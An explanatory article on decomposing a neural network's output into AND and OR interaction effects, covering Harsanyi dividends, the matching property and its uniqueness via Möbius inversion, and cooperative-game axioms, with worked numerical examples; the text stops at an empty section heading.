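# Decomposing a model's output into AND and OR interactions: the Harsanyi dividend and its uniqueness

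## What does it mean to split a model's output into effects of groups of inputs?

A machine-learning model takes an input with many parts, such as the words of a review, and returns a number, such as a score for how favourable the review is. One way to explain the number is to write it as a sum of effects, each belonging to a group of parts. An AND effect is added to the sum only when the whole group is present, and an OR effect is added when any member is. This approach is part of explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. Its mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to credit the members of a group for what they achieve together. The AND effects equal what game theorists call Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi.

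Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, applied the dividend to deep neural networks (DNNs), the layered models behind most current AI. They explain one input at a time, so each new picture or sentence needs its own decomposition. For example, a certain set of pixels may form a head in a picture of a cat and have a large joint effect. The same pixels in a picture of a bus probably form nothing in particular, and their joint effect is then close to zero.

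### Why separate contributions fail

In a linear model the parts of the input do contribute separately. Such a model computes

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ,

and the contribution of input i is simply βᵢxᵢ, as Chen, Covert and colleagues note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). They add that this figure hides a comparison with the value zero; against some other reference value rᵢ, the contribution is βᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). Either way, swapping xᵢ for the reference value changes the output by the same amount whatever the other inputs happen to be. That is what makes it possible to speak of the contribution of a single input at all.

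Nonlinear models have no such guarantee. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, illustrate this with the sentence "sit down and take it easy". The words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", but no two of them do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full phrase adds 3 to a model's score and that its words add nothing unless all three are present. Blanking out any one of the three words then lowers the score by 3. Added together, these drops come to 9, three times the phrase's actual contribution. But if all three words are blanked out first, restoring any one of them alone adds 0, so the three contributions sum to 0.

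In Li and Zhang's second example, "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to make the review negative. Suppose that the score drops by 2 if at least one of them appears. Blanking out either adjective alone changes nothing, because the other is still there, so removing one word at a time suggests that neither matters. Adding each word separately to a sentence with neither gives −2 for each, or −4 in total, which is twice the real drop. No fixed score per word fits every case, because each adjective would need −2 to match the sentences where it appears alone, and the two would then add up to −4 in the sentence that contains both.

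Real explanation methods have the same problem. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model judging the sentiment of "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words one by one gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails". Neither word is positive on its own, and blanking out only "never" turns the judgement from positive to negative. The favourable reading comes from the double negative, which a list of word scores cannot represent.

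### Masked inputs and the function v(S)

To measure joint effects, researchers must observe how the model behaves when parts of the input are missing. An *input variable* is one unit of the input that the researcher can keep or mask. The n variables form the set N = {1, 2, …, n}. The researcher decides what counts as a unit. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, used words or short phrases for language models, patches for images, and parts such as the seat or the front wheel for three-dimensional scans of motorbikes. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, preferred whole words to tokens, the chunks into which a large language model (LLM) splits text, because different models split the same word differently. Any part of the input left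 out of N is never masked and serves as fixed background. In Qin and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, for example, the words of the question and its options were variables and the surrounding prompt template was background.

*Masking* a variable means replacing it with a *baseline value*, a stand-in for its absence. If rᵢ is the baseline value of variable i, then the masked input x_S, which keeps the variables in S, has

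- xᵢ in position i, if i belongs to S;
- rᵢ in position i, if it does not.

To remove a word from a text, Qin and colleagues replace it with a special mask token. Masking "green" in "He is a green hand" (a green hand is a beginner) leaves the other words unchanged. In image models, Zhang and colleagues overwrite a patch's features in an early layer with a fixed vector. In the motorbike scans, they move all the points of the masked part to the centre of the cloud. None of these methods perfectly represents a missing input, and Chen and colleagues say the choice of baseline is somewhat arbitrary and heavily influences the resulting explanation.

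The model's answer also has to be a single number. Most of the work on AND and OR effects uses the log odds of the correct class or, for a language model, of the next token. If the model gives the right answer probability p, the log odds are

log( p / (1 − p) ).

The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), is 0 at p = 0.5, about 2.2 at p = 0.9, and about 4.6 at p = 0.99. Unlike a probability, it has no upper or lower limit, so effects can keep adding up in either direction. Researchers can also use other outputs, such as the raw score that a classifier computes for a class before converting its scores into probabilities. The size of every effect depends on this choice.

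With these choices made, v(S) denotes the model's scalar output when the input keeps the variables in S and baseline values replace the rest. So v(N) is the output on the original input, and v(∅) is the output when every variable is masked. (Notation varies. Kang and colleagues write S for the words they mask, not for the words they keep.)

Each of the n variables is either kept or masked, so there are 2ⁿ masked inputs, counting the one with nothing masked. The six words of "sit down and take it easy" give 64, ten variables give 1,024, and a 5 × 5 grid of image patches gives 33,554,432. Each masked input needs its own run of the model. Zhang and colleagues call the number of runs for the grid intractable, and they used ten selected patches in their main image experiments.

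An explanation of the model's behaviour on all these inputs must reproduce 2ⁿ numbers. One score per variable plus a constant gives only n + 1 numbers, or 11 compared with 1,024 when n is 10. N has 2ⁿ subsets, so one score per subset gives as many numbers as there are masked inputs.

### Trigger functions

Each group S can have an effect, a number that may be positive or negative. A *trigger function* is the rule, with value 0 or 1, that determines whether the effect counts on a given masked input. Let T be the set of variables that the masked input keeps. The two rules are:

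- **AND:** t_and(S, T) = 1 if every variable in S belongs to T, and 0 otherwise.
- **OR:** t_or(S, T) = 1 if at least one variable in S belongs to T, and 0 otherwise.

Masking any one of the three words in "take it easy" switches the AND trigger to 0. The OR trigger for "boring" and "disappointing" stays at 1 until both words are masked. When S contains a single variable, the AND and OR rules are the same.

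Writing I_and(S) and I_or(S) for the effects, the general form is a sum of effect times trigger:

v(T) = v(∅) + Σ I_and(S) · t_and(S, T) + Σ I_or(S) · t_or(S, T),

where both sums run over the non-empty subsets S of N. The effects are the same for every T. Only the triggers change from one masked input to the next, and the equation has to hold, exactly or to within a small error, for all 2ⁿ of them. The constant v(∅) is there because a model seldom returns exactly zero on a fully masked input.

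Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) give examples from trained language models in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*. In one prompt, the words "strong" and "spatial" had an AND effect of +0.87 on the log odds that the next token would be "variation", which by itself multiplies the odds by about 2.4. In another, "fly" and "airspace" had an OR effect of −0.53 on the log odds of "rules", which by itself multiplies the odds by about 0.59. Lou and colleagues describe AND effects as synergy among words and OR effects as redundancy, since the second word of an OR pair adds nothing once the first is there.

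AND and OR effects are one of several possible sets of building blocks. Kang and colleagues describe the same kind of function with a Fourier transform, in which each term's sign depends on whether an odd or even number of certain variables are present. Zhang and colleagues accept that other representations are possible, and describe their own work as projecting whatever patterns a network has onto AND and OR effects.

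### A running example

For example, a made-up model with three variables has an OR effect of 2 on {1, 2}, an AND effect of 3 on {1, 3}, and no other effects. Here v(13) is short for v({1, 3}).

| Variables kept | OR trigger on {1, 2} | AND trigger on {1, 3} | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | v(∅) = 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | v(1) = 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | v(2) = 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | v(3) = 0 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | v(12) = 2 |
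| 1, 3 | 1 | 1 | v(13) = 5 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | v(23) = 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | v(123) = 5 |

One can think of variables 1 and 2 as near-synonyms, and of variable 3 as a word that means something only in a phrase with variable 1. Adding variable 3 next to variable 1 raises the output by 3, but adding it to an empty input or next to variable 2 has no effect. Variable 2 raises the output by 2 on its own, but adds nothing once variable 1 is present.

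The two middle columns are available only because the recipe was known in advance. A researcher studying a trained model has only the outputs in the right column and must work out the effects from them.

### The vocabulary of cooperative games

Cooperative game theory studies functions that assign a number to every subset of a finite set. Game theory dates from 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. As Serrano explains in the survey *Cooperative Games* (2007), the cooperative branch starts from what each group of players can obtain, leaving out individual moves and strategies, and studies what each player should receive. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day.

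A machine-learning model takes a list of values as its input, not a set of players, so it must first be turned into a game in this sense. Masking does this, and the terms then correspond as follows.

| Cooperative game theory | Model explanation |
|---|---|
| player | input variable |
| coalition | set S of variables that the input keeps |
| grand coalition | N, the unmasked input |
| worth of a coalition | output v(S) |
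| game, or characteristic function | v as a function of S |

Economists were familiar with both kinds of joint effect. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, analysed a market in which some players own a right-hand glove and others a left-hand one. A pair sells for a dollar and an unpaired glove is worthless. A left glove and a right glove therefore have value only together, like the words of a phrase. When there is only one left glove, two right gloves are substitutes, like "boring" and "disappointing".

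The correspondence is formal, and some of the economic meaning is lost. For Shapley, v(S) is what a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the other players do, whereas a model's masked variables stay fixed at their baseline values. Game theorists also usually set v(∅) = 0, as Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues do in *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to using such methods in explainable AI. Subtracting v(∅) from all of a model's outputs makes them meet this convention. Adding a variable may also lower the output. Naudot and colleagues allow for this in explanations by not requiring larger coalitions to be worth more.

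The best-known way to divide the worth of the grand coalition is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. If the players arrive one at a time, with every order equally likely, each player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the worth rises when that player arrives. In symbols, the value of player i is the sum, over all sets S that do not contain i, of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) multiplied by |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!, where |S| is the number of players in S. This fraction is the probability that exactly the players in S arrive before i. In the running example, variable 1 raises the output by 2, 2, 0, 3, 5 and 3 in the orders 123, 132, 213, 231, 312 and 321 respectively, which averages 2.5. The same calculation gives 1 for variable 2 and 1.5 for variable 3, and the three values add up to 5, the output on the full input.

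Those three averages no longer show which variables work together. A linear model whose variables add 2.5, 1 and 1.5, whatever else is present, has the same Shapley values and the same output on the full input as the running example. But with only variables 1 and 2 present, it returns 3.5, while the running example returns 2.

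## What does the matching property require, and why does it fix every AND effect?

If an explanation may use AND effects and nothing else, the model's outputs on the masked inputs determine every effect. Each set S then has a single effect, written I(S) for short. When the input keeps the variables in T, the effects that count are those of the subsets of T. The *matching property* requires these effects to add up to the model's output:

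v(T) = Σ I(S) over all S ⊆ T, for every T ⊆ N.

The empty set is a subset of every T, and its effect is the constant v(∅). Li and Zhang call a measure of AND interactions *faithful* if and only if it has the matching property. Here, "faithful" means only that the effects add up to the right total on all 2ⁿ masked inputs.

Papers differ in how they treat the constant v(∅). *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which calls the property "universal matching property", first subtracts v(∅) from every output, so that the empty set has effect 0, and adds it back at the end. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps v(∅) as a separate term. Both conventions give the same effects for the non-empty sets.

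### A system of equations with one solution

For three variables the matching property amounts to eight equations:

- v(∅) = I(∅)
- v(1) = I(∅) + I(1)
- v(2) = I(∅) + I(2)
- v(3) = I(∅) + I(3)
- v(12) = I(∅) + I(1) + I(2) + I(12)
- v(13) = I(∅) + I(1) + I(3) + I(13)
- v(23) = I(∅) + I(2) + I(3) + I(23)
- v(123) = I(∅) + I(1) + I(2) + I(3) + I(12) + I(13) + I(23) + I(123)

The outputs on the left are known and the effects on the right are unknown, so n variables give 2ⁿ linear equations in 2ⁿ unknowns. Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee exactly one solution. For example, x + y = 1 and 2x + 2y = 3 have no solution, while x + y = 1 and 2x + 2y = 2 have infinitely many.

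The equations determine every effect uniquely because they can be solved in order of set size. The equation for v(T) contains I(T) once, with coefficient 1, and otherwise only the effects of smaller sets. If the sets run from small to large, the coefficients form a triangular matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros above it. The first equation gives I(∅). Substituting that value into the next three gives I(1), I(2) and I(3), and so on up to the full set. Each step has exactly one answer because the only unknown left has coefficient 1.

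This argument holds for any model. The function v need not be smooth, and it need not increase when variables are added. Ren and colleagues, in the paper that applied the dividend to neural networks, note that the match also holds when the input variables are statistically dependent, and that changing the baseline values changes the effects but leaves the match exact. If we assign a random number to each of the 2ⁿ subsets of N, a set of AND effects still reproduces those numbers exactly, so an exact match is no evidence that a network has learned anything.

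### Solving from small sets to large

Solving the equations in order gives, for sets of size 0, 1, 2 and 3:

- I(∅) = v(∅)
- I(1) = v(1) − v(∅)
- I(12) = v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅)
- I(123) = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(∅)

The effect of a single variable is the change in output when we unmask it in a fully masked input. The effect of a pair is the output with only that pair unmasked, minus the constant and the two single effects. In general, the effect of T is v(T) minus the effects of all the smaller sets inside T. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) gives this formula for games.

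In the "take it easy" example, every term in the last formula except v(123) is zero, so the three words have an AND effect of 3, which is the phrase's actual contribution.

The pattern of signs continues for larger sets:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(L) over all L ⊆ S.

The formula adds v(L) when |S| − |L| is even and subtracts it when |S| − |L| is odd. (Some papers print the exponent as |L| − |S|, which gives the same sign.) The sum uses only inputs that keep a subset of S and mask everything else, so computing the effect of one group of three words takes eight runs of the model, however long the text is.

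Li and Zhang's note misprints the formula for the AND interaction, with v(S) inside the sum where v(L) should be. The same error recurs in the optimisation problem later in the note. Code that copied the misprinted formula would give every non-empty set an effect of exactly 0, because v(S) does not vary with L and so factors out of the sum, leaving only signs that add up to zero.

### Why the signs cancel

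That same cancellation proves the general formula. Take two sets L ⊆ T, and let m be the number of variables in T that are not in L. Now consider every set S that lies between them, so that L ⊆ S ⊆ T, and give it the sign (−1)^(|S|−|L|). The number of such sets with k variables more than L is the binomial coefficient C(m, k), the number of ways to choose k things from m. By the binomial theorem, the signs add up to

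C(m, 0) − C(m, 1) + C(m, 2) − … + (−1)^m C(m, m) = (1 − 1)^m.

The sum is 0 whenever m is at least 1. For example, when m = 3 it is 1 − 3 + 3 − 1 = 0. If m = 0, then L and T are the same set, so only one S lies between them and the sum is 1.

The *Formalization Blueprint for “An Introduction to Algebraic Combinatorics” by Darij Grinberg*, which sets human-readable proofs beside statements in a computer proof language, proves the same result without binomial coefficients. The proof uses one variable q that is in T but not in L, and pairs each intermediate set that lacks q with the same set plus q. The two sets in a pair differ in size by one, so their terms have opposite signs and cancel, making the whole sum zero.

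To show that the formula has the matching property, substitute it into the sum of effects for any T:

Σ_{S ⊆ T} I(S) = Σ_{S ⊆ T} Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(L) = Σ_{L ⊆ T} v(L) · [ Σ_{L ⊆ S ⊆ T} (−1)^(|S|−|L|) ] = v(T).

The middle step only changes the order of addition. The bracket is zero for every L except T, so only v(T) remains.

For uniqueness, suppose that some other effects J(S) also match the model on every masked input. Then v(L) is the sum of J(P) over all P ⊆ L. Putting this into the formula for I(S) gives

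I(S) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|L|) Σ_{P ⊆ L} J(P) = Σ_{P ⊆ S} J(P) · [ Σ_{P ⊆ L ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|L|) ] = J(S).

The bracket is again zero unless P = S. The supposed alternative J therefore equals I on every set.

In the supplement to the same paper, Ren and colleagues also use the binomial sum to show that the dividends match. They prove uniqueness by induction on the size of S. If two matching sets of effects agree on everything smaller than S, the equation for v(S) forces them to agree on S too. The induction follows the same steps as solving the triangular system from the top down.

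### The running example in AND effects

The made-up model has an OR effect of 2 on {1, 2} and an AND effect of 3 on {1, 3}. A researcher who sees only its eight outputs and allows only AND effects gets the following:

| Set | Calculation from the outputs | AND effect |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 2 − 0 | 2 |
| {2} | 2 − 0 | 2 |
| {3} | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 | −2 |
| {1, 3} | 5 − 2 − 0 + 0 | 3 |
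| {2, 3} | 2 − 2 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 5 − 2 − 5 − 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 − 0 | 0 |

We can check this on two masked inputs. When only variables 1 and 2 are present, the effects of ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 2} sum to 0 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, which is v(12). When only variables 1 and 3 are present, the effects of ∅, {1}, {3} and {1, 3} sum to 0 + 2 + 0 + 3 = 5, which is v(13).

The AND-only explanation recovers the AND effect of 3 on {1, 3} unchanged, but it has no OR terms, so it must express the OR effect as a combination of AND effects. Variables 1 and 2 each raise the output by 2 on their own, so each gets an effect of 2. These effects add up to 4, but the model returns 2 when only these two variables are present, so the pair {1, 2} gets an effect of −2. The negative effect means that the pair raises the output by less than the sum of the variables' separate contributions, not that the model lowers the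 output when both are present.

A negative effect can also come from variables that work against each other. If v(12) were 1 instead of 2, the pair's effect would be −3, and adding variable 2 when variable 1 is already present would reduce the output from 2 to 1. Telling redundancy from opposition requires adding up the effects. The same addition changes the output by I(2) + I(12), which is 2 − 2 = 0 in the running example (redundancy) and 2 − 3 = −1 in the altered one (opposition).

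Negative effects are common in games and in trained networks. They can occur even in the games Dehez deals with, in which two separate coalitions never lose by joining forces. In a majority vote among three people, any two can win, so v is 1 for each pair and for all three. Each pair has a dividend of 1. These add up to 3, so the full group's dividend must be −2 to bring the total to 1. In *Where We Have Arrived*, Ren and colleagues computed effects for a network that classifies three-dimensional scans. For motorbikes, the light and the front wheel usually had a positive joint effect, while the front wheel, back frame and middle frame usually had a negative one. The negative sign alone does not show whether the three parts were redundant or made "motorbike" less likely.

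### Coordinates and polynomials

Game theorists reach the same numbers by asking how to build any game out of simple ones. The *unanimity game* for a set S gives 1 to every coalition that contains all of S and 0 to every other coalition. This is the AND trigger for S, seen as a function of the variables present. The matching property therefore has a second form:

v = Σ I(S) · u_S over all S ⊆ N,

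where u_S is the unanimity game for S, and u_∅ equals 1 everywhere. Since every v has exactly one such expansion, the unanimity games form a *basis* for all set functions on N, and the AND effects are the coordinates of v in that basis.

The outputs are also coordinates, in a simpler basis whose members each equal 1 on one subset and 0 on all others. Going from outputs to AND effects is therefore a change of coordinates. In *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens call v and its dividends two representations of the same object because each uniquely determines the other, so converting between them loses no information.

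The basis can also consist of products. Let zᵢ be 1 if variable i is present and 0 if it is masked. The product of the zᵢ over all i in S is 1 only when the whole of S is present, so it equals the AND trigger. The expansion of v becomes a polynomial in these 0/1 variables, and for the running example it is

f(z) = 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₁z₂ + 3z₁z₃.

Such a polynomial is *multilinear*, meaning that no variable appears with a power above 1. Since z₁² equals z₁ when z₁ is 0 or 1, higher powers would add nothing and would let different polynomials represent the same function. Without them, exactly one polynomial represents each function on the 2ⁿ combinations of zeros and ones. Grabisch and colleagues note that the polynomial's coefficients are the dividends.

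The polynomial also explains where the alternating signs come from. With two variables, one can write down a function that has the right value on each masked input:

f(z) = v(∅)(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) + v(1) z₁(1 − z₂) + v(2)(1 − z₁)z₂ + v(12) z₁z₂.

On any masked input, one of the four products is 1 and the other three are 0. Multiplying out the brackets gives z₁z₂ the coefficient v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅), which is I(12). Each minus sign comes from a factor (1 − zᵢ), which appears when variable i is masked in the corresponding output.

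The letters z₁, z₂ and z₃ record presence and absence, not the pixel values or word vectors that the network receives. The polynomial agrees with the network only where every z is 0 or 1. Grabisch and colleagues credit Guillermo Owen with extending the polynomial in 1972 to fractions between 0 and 1. At z₁ = z₂ = z₃ = ½, the running example gives 1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.75 = 2.25, the average of its eight outputs. A network given a half-faded input could return something quite different.

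### From bargaining to Möbius inversion

This mathematics is decades older than its use on neural networks. As Dehez recounts, Shapley showed in 1953 that the unanimity games form a basis for the games on a given set of players. Harsanyi introduced dividends in 1959 and developed the idea in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963), where the members of each coalition bargain over the dividends it will pay them.

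In that setting, a player can collect a share of the dividend from each coalition they belong to. By the matching property, the dividends of all the coalitions inside S add up to v(S), the amount S can earn, so every coalition can afford the payments due within it. A negative dividend is a charge on the members. Harsanyi found that if each coalition divides its dividend equally among its members, every player ends up with their Shapley value.

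Work on optimisation led to the polynomial at about the same time. Foldes and Hammer (2000), in *Monotone, Horn and Quadratic Pseudo-Boolean Functions*, trace the term *pseudo-Boolean function* to a 1963 paper by Peter Hammer, Ivo Rosenberg and Sergiu Rudeanu. A pseudo-Boolean function takes zeros and ones and returns a real number, which makes it the same thing as a set function. Hammer and Rudeanu studied these functions in a 1968 book, and Grabisch and colleagues credit them with the result that each one has a unique multilinear polynomial.

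*On the Foundations of Combinatorial Theory* (Rota, 1964) gives the most general account, which covers sums over any partially ordered set, where some members come before others but many pairs may have no order between them. The order of whole numbers is a simple, familiar case. If a shop's running total of sales is 3, 5 and 9 after one, two and three days, subtracting the previous total from each one gives daily sales of 3, 2 and 4. Subsets are also ordered, with L before S if S contains L. The output v(T) is a kind of running total that adds up the AND effects of all the subsets of T, including T itself.

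To recover the amounts from the totals, Rota uses the *Möbius function*, a table of weights that works like subtraction. August Möbius found the original version in 1832 for whole numbers ordered by divisibility. For subsets the weight is (−1)^(|S|−|L|), which is why mathematicians call I(S) a Möbius coefficient. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Möbius inversion* states that the totals are sums of the amounts if and only if the amounts are the weighted sums of the totals. One direction shows that such amounts exist, and the other that they are unique. Rota credited Louis Weisner, Philip Hall and Morgan Ward with earlier versions of the inversion formula.

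Rota derived the weights for subsets one element at a time. Each element is either absent or present, and its weight is −1 if it goes from absent to present and 1 if it does not change. The weights for n elements multiply, so each variable in S that is missing from L contributes a factor of −1.

The same idea gives a quick way to compute all the effects. We start with the list of outputs. For each set that contains variable 1, we take its entry and subtract the entry for the same set without variable 1. We then do the same for variable 2, using the new list, and then for variable 3.

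| Set | Output | After variable 1 | After variable 2 | After variable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {2} | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {1, 2} | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 5 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

The last column contains the AND effects. Each of the n passes needs one subtraction for half of the sets, which makes n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ subtractions in all. For ten variables that is 5,120 subtractions, whereas applying the general formula to each set separately would involve 59,049 terms. Either amount of arithmetic is trivial for a computer, and most of the computing time goes into the 1,024 runs of the model.

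### What the application to neural networks added

Ren and colleagues took the function v from a trained network and arranged the effects in a three-layer graph, which they call a causal graph. The bottom layer has one node per input variable, which is 1 if the variable is present and 0 if it is masked. Each middle node stands for a set S of input variables and switches on when all of S is present. The single top node adds up the effects of the sets that are switched on. "Causal" refers to the inputs' effect on the network's output, and Ren and colleagues say explicitly that they do not mean true causes hidden in the data.

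In the main text of the 2023 conference version, Ren and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers only existence, not uniqueness. It states that if the graph has a node for every subset and the effects are Harsanyi dividends, the graph's output equals the network's on all 2ⁿ masked inputs. Before the theorem, they write that "at least one causal graph" can do this. In the supplement, they repeat the theorem and add that the dividend is "the unique metric that satisfies the faithfulness requirement". Later papers usually cite this stronger version. Li and Zhang, for example, credit Ren and colleagues with proving that the dividend is the unique faithful measure of AND interactions.

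Li and Zhang's uniqueness claim holds only for "AND interactions". The proof assumes that each effect has an AND trigger and shows that only one set of numbers then reproduces the model's outputs. It does not rule out explanations with other triggers. For example, the recipe in the running example also reproduces all eight outputs, using an OR effect of 2 on {1, 2} and no negative numbers.

The uniqueness was already known, since it follows from Shapley's basis and from Möbius inversion. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the dividend comes from game theory, and claim to be the first to use it for the effects in such a causal graph. Their contribution was to apply the identity to the masked outputs of neural networks, and to report experiments in which most of the resulting effects are close to zero.

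That second finding could make the graph useful for prediction. Ren and colleagues present the theorem as a guarantee that the graph can predict the network's output on randomly masked inputs. But computing all 2ⁿ effects requires running the network on all 2ⁿ masked inputs, so the graph only reproduces outputs that are already known. It saves work only if a small number of effects is enough and they can be found without running every case.

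### Matching every output, or only the full one

Many explanation methods satisfy a much weaker condition called *efficiency*: the effects must add up to the output on the full input. For AND effects this is

v(N) = Σ I(S) over all S ⊆ N,

which is the matching property for the single case T = N. Ren and colleagues list it separately in their supplement, among the properties that the dividend shares with other measures from game theory.

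Efficiency is a single equation, so many different assignments of effects satisfy it. In the running example, a researcher could give an effect of 5 to {1, 2, 3} and 0 to every other set, and the total on the full input would be right. But with variable 2 masked, this explanation gives 0 and the model returns 5. For ten variables, there are 1,024 effects, and matching imposes 1,024 conditions on them where efficiency imposes one.

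The matching property requires a single list of effects that stays the same for every masked input. Only the set of triggered effects changes. Requiring efficiency separately on each masked input is not enough, because the scores could then change from one input to the next. Shapley values meet this weaker requirement if we recompute them for the variables that are present, as they add up to the model's output each time (apart from the constant v(∅), which is 0 here). In the running example, the recomputed value of variable 1 is 2 on its own, 1 next to variable 2, 3.5 next to variable 3, and 2.5 on the full input.

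Ren and colleagues claim that earlier explanation methods cannot reproduce a network's outputs on masked inputs. This is true of methods that give each variable one fixed score, for any model in which variables interact. But the comparison is uneven, because those methods summarise the model in n scores and the dividends use 2ⁿ. Other measures that assign a number to every subset can hold as much information as the dividends. Grabisch and colleagues prove that v can be recovered in full from the Shapley interaction index, which extends the Shapley value from single players to groups. The formula is more complicated than the one for dividends, because adding up the index values of the subsets of T does not in general give v(T).

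## Which axioms of cooperative game theory single out the AND interaction?

The Shapley interaction index and the Harsanyi dividends contain the same information about a model but assign different numbers to many groups of variables. Both are *interaction indices*, rules that assign a number I(S) to each set S of players in a game v to express how those players interact. When more than one game is involved, this number is written I(v, S). Game theorists choose between interaction indices using *axioms*, conditions they think a good index should meet.

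Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, observe that authors use axioms either to prove that a method is unique or to show that it has desirable qualities. Papers that apply the dividend to neural networks mostly only list its qualities. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, prove that the dividend satisfies seven axioms and call it a "trustworthy metric" on those grounds. *Disentangling Regional Primitives for Image Generation* (2024) repeats the list for the same purpose. The dividend is also the only index that satisfies all seven axioms, and two of them are enough to prove this.

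### The seven axioms

The table follows the list in Li and Zhang's *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023).

| Axiom | Condition | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Σ I(S) over all S ⊆ N equals v(N) | The effects add up to the output on the full input. |
| Linearity | If u = v + w, then I(u, S) = I(v, S) + I(w, S) | Adding two models' outputs adds their effects. |
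| Dummy | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) + v({i}) for every S without i, then I(S ∪ {i}) = 0 for every non-empty S without i | A variable that always adds the same amount interacts with nothing. |
| Symmetry | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then I(S ∪ {i}) = I(S ∪ {j}) for every such S | Interchangeable variables have the same effects. |
| Anonymity | If π renumbers the variables, then I(πv, πS) = I(v, S) | The numbering of the variables makes no difference. |
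| Recursion | I(S ∪ {i}) = I(S, with i always present) − I(S) | A group's effect is the change in a smaller group's effect when one more variable joins. |
| Interaction distribution | If v(S) = c whenever S contains T, and 0 otherwise, then I(T) = c and every other effect is 0 | A model that responds only to one complete group has only one effect. |

(Ren and colleagues misprint the last condition. Their output is 0 "if T ⊊ S", which contradicts the line before it. It should be 0 for every S that lacks some member of T.)

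The running example has AND effects of 2 on {1}, 2 on {2}, −2 on {1, 2} and 3 on {1, 3}. They add up to 5, the output on the full input, as efficiency requires. Linearity lets us work out the effects of the model's OR and AND parts separately, then add them. The OR part has effects of 2, 2 and −2, and the AND part has an effect of 3. Recursion gives the effect of {1, 2} as the change in what variable 1 adds when variable 2 is unmasked. Variable 1 adds 2 when variable 2 is masked and 0 when it is present, so the effect is −2.

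Linearity applies to whichever output the researcher has chosen as v. If v is the log odds, averaging two networks' log odds also averages their interaction effects, but averaging their probabilities generally does not.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) illustrates the dummy axiom with a three-player game. Players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 2 and 4 on their own. The pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are worth 3, 5 and 7, and all three players together are worth 8. Player 1 adds exactly 1 to every coalition, so every dividend that involves player 1 and another player is 0. The only interaction is between players 2 and 3, who are worth 1 more together than separately.

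The dummy condition implicitly requires v(∅) = 0, because it must hold for every S without i, including the empty set, where it becomes v({i}) = v(∅) + v({i}). A network that returns 0.4 on a fully masked input therefore has no dummy variables by this definition, even if it ignores half of its input. Subtracting v(∅) from every output fixes this, so we assume v(∅) = 0 from here on.

The symmetry axiom is also redundant given anonymity. If two variables are interchangeable, swapping their labels leaves the game unchanged, so anonymity already gives them equal effects. Gevaert and Saeys point out that symmetry is the weaker condition, and that many authors call anonymity "symmetry".

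### Five of the axioms do not rule out the Shapley value

The axioms of efficiency, linearity, dummy, symmetry and anonymity do not single out the AND interaction. A rule that gives each single variable its Shapley value and every larger group 0 also satisfies all five, even though it ignores interactions. In the running example, this rule assigns 2.5, 1 and 1.5 to the three variables and 0 to the pair {1, 3}, although variables 1 and 3 have a joint effect of 3.

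Game theorists use almost the same axioms to prove that the Shapley value is unique. Gevaert and Saeys's version of the proof starts with the unanimity game for a set R. Players outside R add nothing, so they get 0. The members of R are interchangeable and their shares must add up to 1, so each gets 1/|R|. Linearity then extends the result to all other games.

That proof works because only single players can receive a share of the 1. An interaction index can also assign part of it to R as a whole or to smaller groups inside R, and the same axioms do not determine how much each receives.

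### Two axioms are enough

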